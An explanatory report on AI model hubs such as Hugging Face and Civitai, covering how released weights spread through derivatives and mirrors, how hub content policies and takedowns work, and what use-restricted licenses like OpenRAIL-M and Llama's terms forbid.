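# Model hubs, use-restricted licenses and gated access: how private rules on released AI models work and whether they limit misuse

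## What are model hubs, and what private rules apply to released weights?

A model hub is a website where people upload, find and download trained AI models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, according to Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Anyone who downloads one of those models can run it, alter it and pass it on, but three kinds of private rule may still apply: the hub's content policy, the developer's license and a gate. Some models have a gate, which requires people to log in and accept terms, or wait for the owner's approval, before they can download.

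### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A language model with 27 billion parameters is a set of files holding 27 billion numbers, together with a short description of how to combine them. At two bytes a number, the files come to about 54 gigabytes. A developer that keeps these files on its own servers and sells access sees every request, and can log what people ask, filter the answers and close accounts.

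Publishing a model's weights means putting the files where anyone can download them. Such a model is usually called "open weights", which is a weaker standard than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. That omission hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model.

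A downloaded copy works without contacting anyone. Ollama, a company whose free program runs models on a person's own computer, advertises this in *all aboard open models* (2026), which promises models that are "yours to keep", with no permission needed and no data leaving the machine. Although this is marketing, the technical claim is right. If the developer deletes the original page, the copies stay where they are. The hub can count downloads, but neither it nor the developer can see what anyone types into a copy on a laptop. Hubs and developers therefore can't enforce private rules through the copy itself, but they can limit what a hub offers, set conditions on the download, or threaten the person with consequences afterwards.

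### One model's route from developer to user

The Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the model collected more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise Hugging Face had recorded. Many people who run a model like this use other people's versions of it rather than Alibaba's own files.

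Some of those people alter the model. They may train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning) or merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. The result, a model made from someone else's published model, is called a derivative model. Another way to alter a model, which takes less computing, is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adapts the model to a subject or style. Much of a model's content is stored in large square grids of numbers. A grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds almost 16.8 million numbers, and fine-tuning can change all of them. Training a LoRA leaves W unchanged and produces two thin grids, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The computer then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. An amateur with one good graphics card and a few dozen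 photographs can train a LoRA that makes an image model draw a particular person's face. The file is small enough to send to a friend, but it does nothing without the base model it was made for.

Others compress the model. A quantized copy stores each number less precisely. Using four bits instead of sixteen, for example, reduces 54 gigabytes to about 13.5, usually with a modest loss of quality. The model then fits on an ordinary computer with a decent graphics card. A listing of new Hugging Face uploads from 22 August 2026 shows that an account named Unsloth had published a compressed build of Qwen3.8-27B, and that a second account, RunAnywhere, had converted that build for the AI processor in Qualcomm chips. RunAnywhere's version had 32 downloads.

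The last step in the distribution chain is the app that runs the model. Hugging Face's model page lets visitors filter models by compatible app, including Ollama, LM Studio and Draw Things. The user picks a model, waits for it to download and starts typing, often without knowing how many parties have handled the file.

The families that grow this way can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and classified the links between them as fine-tunes, adapters (which include LoRAs), merges and quantizations. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct offspring were quantized copies and five were fine-tunes, and all the later generations descended from two of the fine-tunes. The map relies on documented links and misses any derivative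 whose maker never named the parent, so such counts are best read as minimums. A summer 2026 Hugging Face survey, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of the whole Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day.

Hardly any of this is the original developer's work. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of the same survey, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, the file format that most home-computer apps read, of which Qwen's own team published 54. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that the people who compress, adapt and redistribute models now steer much of what ordinary users can run. A developer may therefore write careful terms for a model but never deal with most of the people who use it.

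Users also copy models without altering them. A mirror is a copy of a model, or a working link to one, kept under another account or on another site. In the best-known case, the image-model hub Civitai banned models of real people, and users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of those models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media found in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

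### The hubs

According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), the defining feature of a model hub is that outsiders can upload models to it. By this test, the popular image generator Midjourney is not a hub, because it runs only its own models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for open weights since 2019. The site takes models of every kind, from speech recognition to protein folding, and runs some of them through Spaces, which lets people use a model in the browser without downloading it. 凤凰网 reported that there were 1.5 million Spaces by the end of November 2026, and that people had created about 2 million new repositories (project folders) in the first ten months of the year. That is roughly 6,500 a day, far more than a staff could read through by hand.

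Downloads are much more concentrated than uploads. In the summer survey, 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire. A moderator could therefore cover nearly all downloads by watching about 45,000 models. That would work well for some harms, but it would be useless against a LoRA of a schoolteacher's face, because a single download can be enough to do the damage.

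Civitai is narrower and more amateur than Hugging Face. CTPwiki's *CivitAI* compares it to an art-sharing site, with galleries that range from oil painting to extreme pornography, whereas Hugging Face looks more like a tool for engineers. LoRAs matter more on Civitai than on any other hub. Its published audience figures are old. The encyclopedia article *Civitai* gives 3 million registered users in November 2023 and 23.2 million monthly visits in April 2024. The site is still active, and Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) records an update on 20 November 2026 that added image search and more options for training models on the site.

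GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software of all kinds. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Stanford figure of over 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Many of those are code and not weights, so the number isn't comparable to Hugging Face's. But GitHub's policies matter here because the code includes the programs that people use to run, alter and compress models.

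Ollama is an app with its own model hub. It says it has 8.9 million developers as users. Its catalogue is short, with 245 models listed on its *Cloud models* page in October 2026. ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is the main Chinese counterpart of Hugging Face, and many Chinese developers publish on both. CivArchive catalogues Civitai's models, including ones that Civitai has deleted, and points visitors to copies that survive elsewhere.

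### Who makes the rules

Private governance means that companies make and enforce rules where one might expect the state to do so. An early case shows how informal it could be. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube following, took an open language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the new model to post over 30,000 times on the same board, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company had no content policy that covered the case. Three days later its chief executive wrote on the model's discussion page that it could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the version that ran in the browser. The staff then decided to block it altogether, and no court or regulator was involved at any point.

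One user objected that "a model is a tool", which points to a basic difficulty for hubs. A social network judges a post by its content, but a hub has to judge a file both by its contents, since a model can reproduce material from its training data, and by what strangers might later do with it, which can't be determined from the file. By November 2023, nine of the eleven marketplaces in Gorwa and Veale's survey had some content policy. One of the two without was Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer network in no known jurisdiction, where it is unclear who would enforce a policy.

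The three kinds of rule differ in author, in reach and in the moment at which they act.

| Rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Where in the chain it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content policy | The company that runs the hub | People who use that hub, above all uploaders | At upload, and for as long as the file stays on the hub |
| License | The developer, often from a standard template | Whoever takes the weights under it, and later recipients if the terms require each person to pass them on | After the download, during use, alteration and sharing |
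| Gate | The model's owner, using the hub's software | Whoever wants the file from that page | At the moment of download |

Content policies, gates and licenses each have a typical weakness. A hub's content policy applies only on its own site, so a model it removes can reappear on another hub within the hour. A gate controls access to one page, so a single approved person can bypass it for everyone else by re-uploading the files. A license can in principle apply to everyone who later receives the model, but it has no effect on a person who ignores it unless somebody finds out and acts. Many models are also released without a use-restricted license, which allows copying and alteration but forbids listed uses. RunAnywhere's build of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, is tagged Apache 2.0, a permissive license, meaning one that puts almost no conditions on what people do with the model.

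### Four things a rule might do

People who say that such rules "work" or "don't work" often mean different effects. Suppose Civitai removes a LoRA that reproduces a particular woman's face, and a man then looks for it there to make sexual images of her.

The removal might stop him, meaning that he cannot get the LoRA or anything that would do the same job. This is the most demanding claim and the easiest to refute, because he needs only one mirror that he can find, or a handful of her photographs and the patience to train a new LoRA. Supporting the claim requires looking for copies and trying the substitutes, since a hub's count of removals doesn't show whether either is still available.

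The removal might only delay a would-be abuser or make misuse harder. He would have to search for an evening, pay someone, or learn unfamiliar software. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing the time, money and skill that misuse requires before and after the rule. Small obstacles can matter much more if most would-be abusers are casual than if most are determined, and that will differ from one harm to another.

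Deterrence means that the man could still get the LoRA but doesn't try because he fears a ban, a lawsuit or exposure. To show this, a researcher needs to know how people who still have the means behave. A drop in uploads on one site isn't enough evidence, because the uploaders may have moved to another.

Finally, a rule might make misuse traceable, so that once the images are circulating, someone can link them, or at least the download, to a person. A gate that records names could help with that even if it blocked nobody. But the record is only as useful as the identity information in it, and a throwaway email address is of little use. Evidence that this works would be a case in which such a record helped an investigator.

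All four are hard to observe directly. Hubs publish downloads, likes and counts of derivatives, but downloads don't measure misuse, because the same file may serve a researcher, a hobbyist and a stalker. Researchers have mostly studied sexual deepfakes and language models with their safeguards removed. A result about casual makers of fake nudes may apply poorly to a fraud ring or someone trying to build a weapon, who probably differ in patience, money and fear of being caught.

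## What do hubs forbid, and how does a model get taken down?

### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

The GPT-4chan dispute showed that a hub has to judge a model by both what it contains and what people might do with it. Gorwa and Veale explain why both are harder to judge than a picture.

A model's contents are hard to judge partly because of memorisation. Someone who types the opening words of a passage from the training data can sometimes get the model to continue it word for word. GPT-J, the model Kilcher used to make GPT-4chan, has memorised at least 1% of its training data, according to research that Gorwa and Veale cite. They argue that if a text is easy to extract, a hub that hosts the model is in effect hosting the text, much as if someone had uploaded it in a compressed archive. Models can also produce things that appear nowhere in their training data, such as a living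 person's voice saying things they never said, or a biography that combines facts from several sources. Gorwa and Veale call this semantic reconstruction. Searching the training data wouldn't reveal it, even if the developer had published the data.

A hub that judges a model by its uses must decide whether to consider what the uploader meant it for, what people have actually done with it, or what it is capable of. Gorwa and Veale compare these tests to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. A moderator can look for intent by reading the model's page. Checking actual use is harder because it happens on other people's computers. Checking capability requires expert testing, and a hub that used this test could end up removing models it has good reason to keep.

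For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models whose pages advertise a use that at least one large hub prohibits or restricts. They tested 170 of these, along with 18 of the general-purpose models they were built from, on 34 harmful prompts, and had another AI model score each picture's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Across all the prompts, the specialised models averaged 3.12 and the general-purpose models 3.07. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the specialised models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers supply. The study doesn't give the general-purpose models' score on the matching prompts alone. Still, a hub that removed models because they can produce harmful images would have trouble justifying keeping the general-purpose ones.

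In practice, hubs mostly judge a model by its name, description, tags and sample images. GitHub bars projects that are designed for or encourage using AI tools to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. Its reviewers look at a project in context, including how the owner has configured and marketed it.

Two older GitHub cases, both from Gorwa and Veale, show how much a program's design and presentation can affect whether it stays up. The program deepfakes_faceswap puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Its developers plainly knew what many people would do with it, since some contributed under anonymous second accounts. But it has other uses, and its page carried a notice against "inappropriate content". GitHub left it up but for a time in 2018 required a login to download it. DeepNude, from 2019, replaced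 the clothes in a photograph with a naked body and worked only on women. GitHub quickly disabled copies of it, though several more were online in late 2023.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on names, labels and descriptions that the uploader supplies. In 2023 Civitai's human moderators checked new images from a model if its uploader had marked it as representing a real person or a minor, but an uploader who wanted to avoid the check could leave the box empty. Wang and colleagues found 66 models with disguised names, such as "Su1cide" and "P_or_n", which a simple keyword filter would miss. They also examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that people use to store archived image models. Of these, 62% had no model card, the page where an uploader describes a model, and another 18% had an empty one.

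### How Hugging Face's rules grew

When Hugging Face opened its model hub, it had no public terms of service, community guidelines or content policy, according to Gorwa and Veale. Its first terms, dated 31 May 2021, dealt with content in one paragraph. That paragraph barred uploads that were misleading or unlawful or that infringed anyone's rights, and it allowed the company to remove any upload "at our sole discretion, if we have a concern about your Content".

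The staff had only that paragraph to guide them when GPT-4chan arrived in June 2022. A graduate student prompted the browser version four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. The staff looked for a way to keep the model available for research, but wrote that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would restrict it to researchers. They blocked the download but left the page and its long argument public.

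That August, the company published a content policy that divided content into "human" and "technical". It set fairly clear rules for human content, meaning comments and discussions. For models and datasets, it only invited feedback and gave no principles for judging them.

A revision in June 2023 dropped the distinction and listed restricted content of every kind. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that models need more analysis than static content, and names consent as a core value, both in what users see and in how the site represents people. Under the new policy, staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it, although the company had no obvious way to observe that use. Gorwa and Veale note that the policy applied different tests to different items: it forbade some content because of what someone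 had "designed" it for, some because it "harms others", and much because it "promotes" something. The list extended to gambling, plagiarism and any breach of an applicable license.

### What the present policy forbids

The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no later version when it last captured the page on 21 October 2026.

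The policy allows pornography but forbids sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent, and all sexual content involving minors. The same passage, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, forbids hate speech, bullying, terrorist content and the glorification of violence or suffering. It also bars uploaders from publishing private information, such as a home address, and from infringing intellectual property.

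Another group of rules concerns computer security and abuse of the site itself. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* lists cryptomining, offering rewards for likes, and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Read literally, the last rule would prohibit any language model that programs well enough to write a virus. Hugging Face hosts many such models, so its staff must apply the rule more narrowly than it is written. A further clause, also reproduced by ConductAtlas, lets the company act against content outside the listed categories as the technology changes, again with consent as the guiding value.

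The policy is least clear about models that reproduce a real person's face but aren't sexual in themselves. 404 Media reported that the policy doesn't explicitly forbid them, while Wang and colleagues, who compared the written rules of seven hubs, classed real-person likenesses as something Hugging Face prohibits or restricts. The 2023 list had a separate item for content published without the consent of the people it represents, which seems to cover these models, but the current sexual-content rule mentions consent only for sexual material. This matters because someone can download a harmless-looking LoRA of a woman's face and combine it with a pornographic model on their own computer, and neither file may look like a violation on its own page.

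### From report to removal

A woman who finds a LoRA of her own face on Hugging Face, beside sexual sample images, can choose "Report the repository" from the menu on its page, pick a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and write a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so the uploader and every other visitor can read her complaint. That process is better suited to a dispute over a biased dataset. The policy also applies to the report itself (ConductAtlas), so an abusive report can get its author into trouble. Staff also receive private reports, as their notices to uploaders show, and there is a separate email address for copyright complaints.

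The staff then review the report. Hugging Face said in a 2023 post on its approach to openness that it judges each case by the model's origin, handling and use, and that the developer can respond publicly. It is unclear how much evidence is enough. A sexual sample image is easy to assess, but a claim that a language model gives unusually good advice on poisons would need expert testing. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs", which would tell complainants what to submit for each type of harm.

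If the staff agree that something is wrong, they have several measures short of removal:

- **An audience tag.** A label, "Not For All Audiences", puts a warning in front of the page. Any user can propose it, but the repository's owner has to accept the proposal. A visitor clicks "View Content" to continue, and can switch the warnings off altogether in the settings.
- **Lower visibility.** The staff can keep a model out of the trending list and users' feeds. This measure appears in the current policy as "unranking" (ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*).
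- **A request to make the model private.** The owner keeps the files, and the public loses access.
- **A gate.** The model stays up, with conditions on the download.

The tag helps people avoid content they don't want to see, and lower visibility means fewer people come across a model by chance. Neither does much to protect the woman in the example, because a man who already has the link can still download the file. Only 11.68% of the Hugging Face repositories that held the image models in Wang and colleagues' collection carried the audience tag.

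Hugging Face can act more gradually on Spaces, which run in the browser, because the owner can change how a Space behaves. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member with the username no-mad told an owner that a private report had led staff to find forbidden images in the Space's gallery. Staff flagged the Space, but the owner could still open and edit it. To start reinstatement, the owner only had to delete the images or add safeguards, then reply to the message. In another case, no-mad began with a warning after several reports and suggested that the owner stop storing every user's results.

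The policy provides for "immediate action" on clear violations. Staff can disable a repository, which stops downloads, and can suspend or close the owner's account. According to ConductAtlas, closing an account removes all of the owner's models, datasets and Spaces, including those that nobody complained about.

Owners who disagree can write to the company's legal department. ConductAtlas found no notice period for suspensions, no criteria for escalation and no deadline for answering complaints. It notes that only users in the European Union can also go to an outside dispute body. Copyright complaints have a more definite timetable. If the uploader files a valid counter-notice, the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action.

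A hub can help developers contest takedown demands, as GitHub has done. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded the removal of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub complied, but restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice. It then set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar demands. By September 2023 it had offered legal help in more than forty cases, according to Gorwa and Veale, who don't know how many developers accepted. A formal counter-notice requires a name, and many developers would rather stay anonymous. Hugging Face has no comparable fund on record.

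### What the machines check

People make most of these decisions on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues describe moderation there as relying heavily on user reports, which helps explain why some violations can stay on the site in plain view. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a single folder of dozens of models, with explicit file names, for making pornographic images of named actresses and singers. Gorwa and Veale had suggested in 2024 that hubs search model descriptions for suspicious keywords and employ staff to look for bad models. A keyword search would have caught these names, though it would miss disguised ones.

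Civitai automates more, mainly because it handles so many images. By late 2023 it was sending every uploaded image through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service, to flag mature content. It has since added filters for the prompts users type into its own image generator and for the resulting images. These filters check only images and prompts, so they can't detect what someone will generate with a downloaded LoRA on their own computer. Users have also complained that the filters delete legitimate work while leaving worse material up.

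Hugging Face does automatically scan uploaded files for malicious code, which is a different danger. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it loads the file. A malicious model file can therefore take over the computer that loads it. The scanner lists the functions a pickle file would call and flags the dangerous ones. A newer format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout.

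The scanner has missed some attacks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's tools had not marked as unsafe. Their makers had used an unusual type of compression and put the harmful instructions at the start of a file that was cut off partway through. The scanner stopped at the error, but a computer loading the file would already have run the instructions. Two files are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a malicious model can pass the scan. Even a perfect scanner would protect only the person downloading the model. It would pass a LoRA made to humiliate someone, because the LoRA contains no malicious code.

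### How the written rules differ

The other hubs forbid many of the same things but differ widely on sex and politics. The table below draws on Wang and colleagues' reading of the policies of Hugging Face, Civitai and two Chinese hubs, ModelScope and the image-model site LiblibAI. Two annotators sorted the rules into 17 types of use, with high agreement. "Yes" means that a policy bans or restricts the use. GitHub was not in their study, and its column covers only its rule on AI tools, though its general rules on obscenity and copyright also apply.

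| Use of the model | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub | ModelScope | LiblibAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explicit anatomy, fluids and fetishes | No | Yes | Only without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic sexual content | No | No | Only without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Likenesses of real people | Yes | Yes | Only sexual, without consent | Yes | Yes |
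| Cruel violence | Yes | Yes | Only extremist propaganda | No | Yes |
| Hate and extremism | Yes | Yes | Only violent extremism | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Political misinformation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Infringement of intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Separate rules | Yes | Yes |

LiblibAI restricts 16 of the 17 types, Civitai ten, ModelScope nine and Hugging Face eight. A longer list doesn't mean stricter enforcement, and some of these counts depend on how the annotators read a vague phrase. For example, Hugging Face's 2023 list mentioned self-harm and disinformation, but the annotators found no rule on either in the 2025 text.

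Wang and colleagues counted a model as harmful if any of the seven hubs restricted its advertised use, which gave a total of 23,947. The most common type by far was sexualised poses and camera angles, with 17,499 models, and neither Hugging Face nor Civitai restricts those. Many of the 23,947 models therefore probably comply with the rules of the site that hosts them. Likenesses of real people, which all seven hubs restrict, account for 935 models. Wang and colleagues regard all their counts as minimums because uploaders can hide what a model is for.

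Civitai wrote its rules in stages, usually under pressure. Its staff said early on that they had copied their terms from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". In mid-2023, after complaints from users and while it was perhaps seeking investors, the company banned sexual violence, child abuse imagery and sexual or suggestive pictures of real people. Pictures of real people had to follow a "conservative high school dress code". In April 2025 payment companies pushed Civitai to ban incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). That ban probably explains the "Yes" for fetishes in a column that otherwise shows pornography as allowed. A month later Civitai banned all models of real people (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

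### What the hubs publish about enforcement

The most detailed figures come from Civitai, which reported them to Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, under voluntary commitments. By January 2025 it had detected more than 252,000 prompts that broke its rules, banned 17,436 accounts and filed 178 reports of confirmed AI-generated child abuse material with NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such cases. It had also removed 183 models optimised to produce such material.

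Of these figures, only the 183 refers to models. The prompts are attempts to use Civitai's own generator, where the company can see what people type, and the account bans cover policy violations of every kind. Thorn's summary doesn't say how many models staff examined or users reported, so a reader can't tell whether 183 is a large or small share of the models that Civitai should have removed. The figures also come from Civitai itself. An earlier report card from Thorn (2024), which relied on the company's account of itself, found no gaps on one of nine sub-principles and some progress on four. Civitai had not started on two, and the other two didn't apply to it.

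Hugging Face keeps a public log of takedown requests from governments and companies, which held ten entries in November 2023. GitHub's similar log includes the full text of each request, whereas Hugging Face has blacked out parts of at least one. Hugging Face's log excludes, by design, ordinary user reports and action staff take on their own initiative, so readers can't tell from it how many complaints the company receives, how long it takes to handle them, how many models it disables for breaking the content policy or how often it reverses its decisions. Gorwa and Veale note that the company also doesn't routinely disclose when it lowers a model's visibility, which is its mildest measure.

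### Xi Jinping and Joe Biden

Because so little is published, outsiders learn how the rules work mostly from individual cases. In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. One was called XiJinPing_Singing and the other, after a nickname that Chinese censors dislike, WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder of the company said one of the models was removed because it served "political purposes", which the terms of the underlying voice-conversion software prohibited, and because impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. 404 Media then found models on the site that did essentially the same with Joe Biden, the US president at the time.

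The rule against impersonation protects Biden as much as Xi. The license argument is narrower, since it would apply to a Biden model only if someone had built it with the same software. Even then, Hugging Face could choose whether to enforce the license. Gorwa and Veale observe that it has no fixed list of licenses it will enforce, so a sentence a hobbyist wrote into a free program's terms became grounds for removing political satire from the largest hub. They propose that hubs enforce only licenses from an approved list, with terms a moderator can apply.

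One possible innocent explanation is that the hub acts only on complaints and nobody had complained about a Biden model. Hugging Face did receive a request to remove XiJinPing_Singing, dated 22 August 2023. It first hid who had sent the request, then attributed it to the rightsholder after the press coverage. The log contained no request for the Winnie-the-Pooh model. When the story appeared in November, Hugging Face had recently confirmed that China was blocking its site, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied any pressure.

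GitHub had faced a similar demand in January 2021, when the Beijing Network Industry Association asked it to remove Xi voice generators for harming "national honor and interest". That request relied on Chinese law, and GitHub apparently declined to apply it worldwide, since many of the projects were still available from European IP addresses when Gorwa and Veale checked. The request to Hugging Face led to a worldwide removal, under a license clause that applies in every country.

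## What do use-restricted licenses say, and which models carry them?

The license clause that Hugging Face cited against the Xi Jinping models came from the terms of one voice-conversion program. Developers can also use a standard license that lists forbidden uses. Many of these licenses derive from one published in August 2022 by BigScience (2022), an open research project that built the language model BLOOM.

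### One license, clause by clause

That license is the BigScience OpenRAIL-M. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, a family of use-restricted licenses. "Open" means people may use, alter and share the model freely apart from those restrictions, and "M" means the license covers a model rather than an app or source code.

Everyone who contributed to the model gives the user a free, worldwide and perpetual copyright license to copy, alter and distribute it, and a similar license for any patents involved. Businesses may use the model without paying. The licensor claims no rights in what the model produces, but the user may not use that output for a forbidden purpose.

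An attachment to the license lists thirteen forbidden uses. Users may not break any applicable law, exploit or harm minors, spread verifiable falsehoods to harm people, or reveal personal information that someone could use to harm an individual. They may not harass people, impersonate them without consent (the text gives deepfakes as an example), or publish the model's output without disclosing that a machine made it. Other items cover discrimination, manipulation of vulnerable groups, some automated legal decisions, medical advice, and work for courts, police and immigration authorities. The list has no item on weapons or malicious software, so someone who used the model to write a virus would mainly be violating the general rule against breaking the law.

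**The restrictions carry over to modified versions of the model.** A company that fine-tunes the model and publishes the result may choose a different license, but that license must contain the same restrictions as an "enforceable provision". The company must also tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of the original license and mark the files it changed. A hobbyist who then compresses the company's version takes on the same duties, as does anyone who builds on the compressed copy. The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, a compliance guide from the Korean phone company SK Telecom, accordingly requires the same or equivalent restrictions on any model fine-tuned from BLOOM.

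The license's broad definition of a derivative includes a new model trained on text that the original generated, if the aim is to make the new model perform similarly. Such a model can inherit the restrictions even if it contains none of the original's weights. Running the model as an online service also counts as distribution.

**Termination.** No clause ends the license when someone uses the model in a forbidden way. The only termination clause ends the patent license if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the model. The copyright license is "irrevocable" but subject to the license's other terms, so it is debatable whether someone who uses the model to harass people has lost permission to use it or has only breached a contract. The difference matters because a licensor may have separate claims for intellectual property infringement and breach of contract, as *Behavioral Use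 Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) explains.

The successor license is clearer on this point. BigCode, a project that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow ran to build a code-writing model, published it in 2023. The license grants rights only on condition that users obey the restrictions, drops the word "irrevocable", and describes itself as both a copyright license and a contract. Both versions reserve the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but that right has little practical effect on a copy that never connects to an outside server.

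### Llama, Gemma and the separate policy

Meta splits its terms between two documents. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants the rights, sets the commercial terms, and makes the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* binding by reference. That policy, published separately on Meta's website, lists the forbidden uses. Users promise not to use the model for those purposes "or allow others to use" it for them. The promise about others could matter a good deal to a company that offers Llama to the public.

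Anyone who shares Llama or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement, and Meta's acceptable use policy comes with it. The makers of Bode, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, also published that policy as the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*.

Meta's agreement does let the company end the license if the user breaches any term, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. The license also has commercial conditions that the OpenRAIL licenses don't have. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate license. Meta can also grant exceptions to its prohibitions. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it considers requests from researchers, government agencies and others case by case.

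A developer can easily update a policy on a web page, but the Llama 4 agreement has no rule on whether someone who downloaded the model in 2025 must obey later versions of Meta's policy.

Google used the same two-part design for earlier generations of its Gemma models, with a Prohibited Use Policy. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) compares the harassment clauses of BigScience, Llama and Gemma. BigScience bars users from harassing others, Llama's policy also covers promoting or facilitating harassment, and Gemma's covers generating content that does so. The clauses have much the same aim, but a developer who combines these models has to read all three.

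### Vague wording and clashing terms

Many of the BigScience clauses seem broader than their purpose requires. A flat ban on medical advice would stop a doctor from using the model to get a second opinion, and a ban on "disparaging" others could apply to a negative restaurant review. BigCode narrowed several of these clauses a year later.

| Subject | BigScience, 2022 | BigCode, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
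| Impersonation | Forbidden without the person's consent | Forbidden if the purpose is to deceive |
| Harassment and defamation | Forbidden | Forbidden if intentional |
| Discrimination | Forbidden if intended, or if it is the effect | Forbidden if intended |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden as a substitute for professional care |
| Courts, police, immigration | Forbidden to generate information for their use | Forbidden to automate decisions fully |
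| Malicious software | No clause | Forbidden |

BigCode's narrower wording is fairer to honest users, but it is harder to enforce because someone has to show what a user intended. It also covers fewer deepfakes. A man who posts fake sexual images of a colleague without her consent, and labels them as fake, breaks the BigScience impersonation clause. Under BigCode's version, he could argue that he deceived nobody, though the clauses on harassment and illegal acts might still apply.

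The first license for Stable Diffusion, the image model that made amateur deepfakes much easier, was CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which was adapted from the BigScience text. According to Responsible AI Licenses' *FAQ*, the adaptation removed the duty to disclose machine-made content and the ban on impersonation without consent. A person who makes sexual deepfakes with the model may still be breaking the license, but only under its more general clauses on harassment, minors and illegal use.

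Licenses can also conflict. The GPL, a free-software license, lets people use a program for any purpose and requires anyone who passes it on to preserve that freedom. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that a developer whose project includes GPL code may therefore be unable to put an OpenRAIL license on the result. They add that a project built from parts under different restricted licenses will probably have to follow the strictest of them. Some developers combine the terms anyway. The documentation of ccBT, a file-sharing program, puts the GPL alongside a RAIL license that forbids military use and doesn't permit derivatives, so a user who wants to share a modified copy has permission only under the GPL.

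### From a 2018 proposal to a standard form

The Responsible AI Licenses initiative, a group that includes AI researchers and lawyers, proposed restricted licenses for AI in 2018. Contractor and colleagues set out the full case in a paper first circulated in 2020. At the time, a developer worried about misuse could either publish a model without conditions or withhold it, as OpenAI had done with the largest version of GPT-2. Companies had written dozens of ethical guidelines, but nobody outside the companies enforced them, and legislation was slow. Licensing offered a middle course under existing law, because an owner who can refuse permission to use a work can also give permission on conditions. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that, to enforce a license, the owner has to notice a violation and be prepared to go to court or arbitration.

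BLOOM, which BigScience released in 2022, was the first prominent model with a use-restricted license. BigScience wrote a RAIL license specifically for BLOOM, then generalised the text into the OpenRAIL-M so that any developer could use it. Stable Diffusion adopted an OpenRAIL-M license within days. Meta put use restrictions on Llama 2 in 2023.

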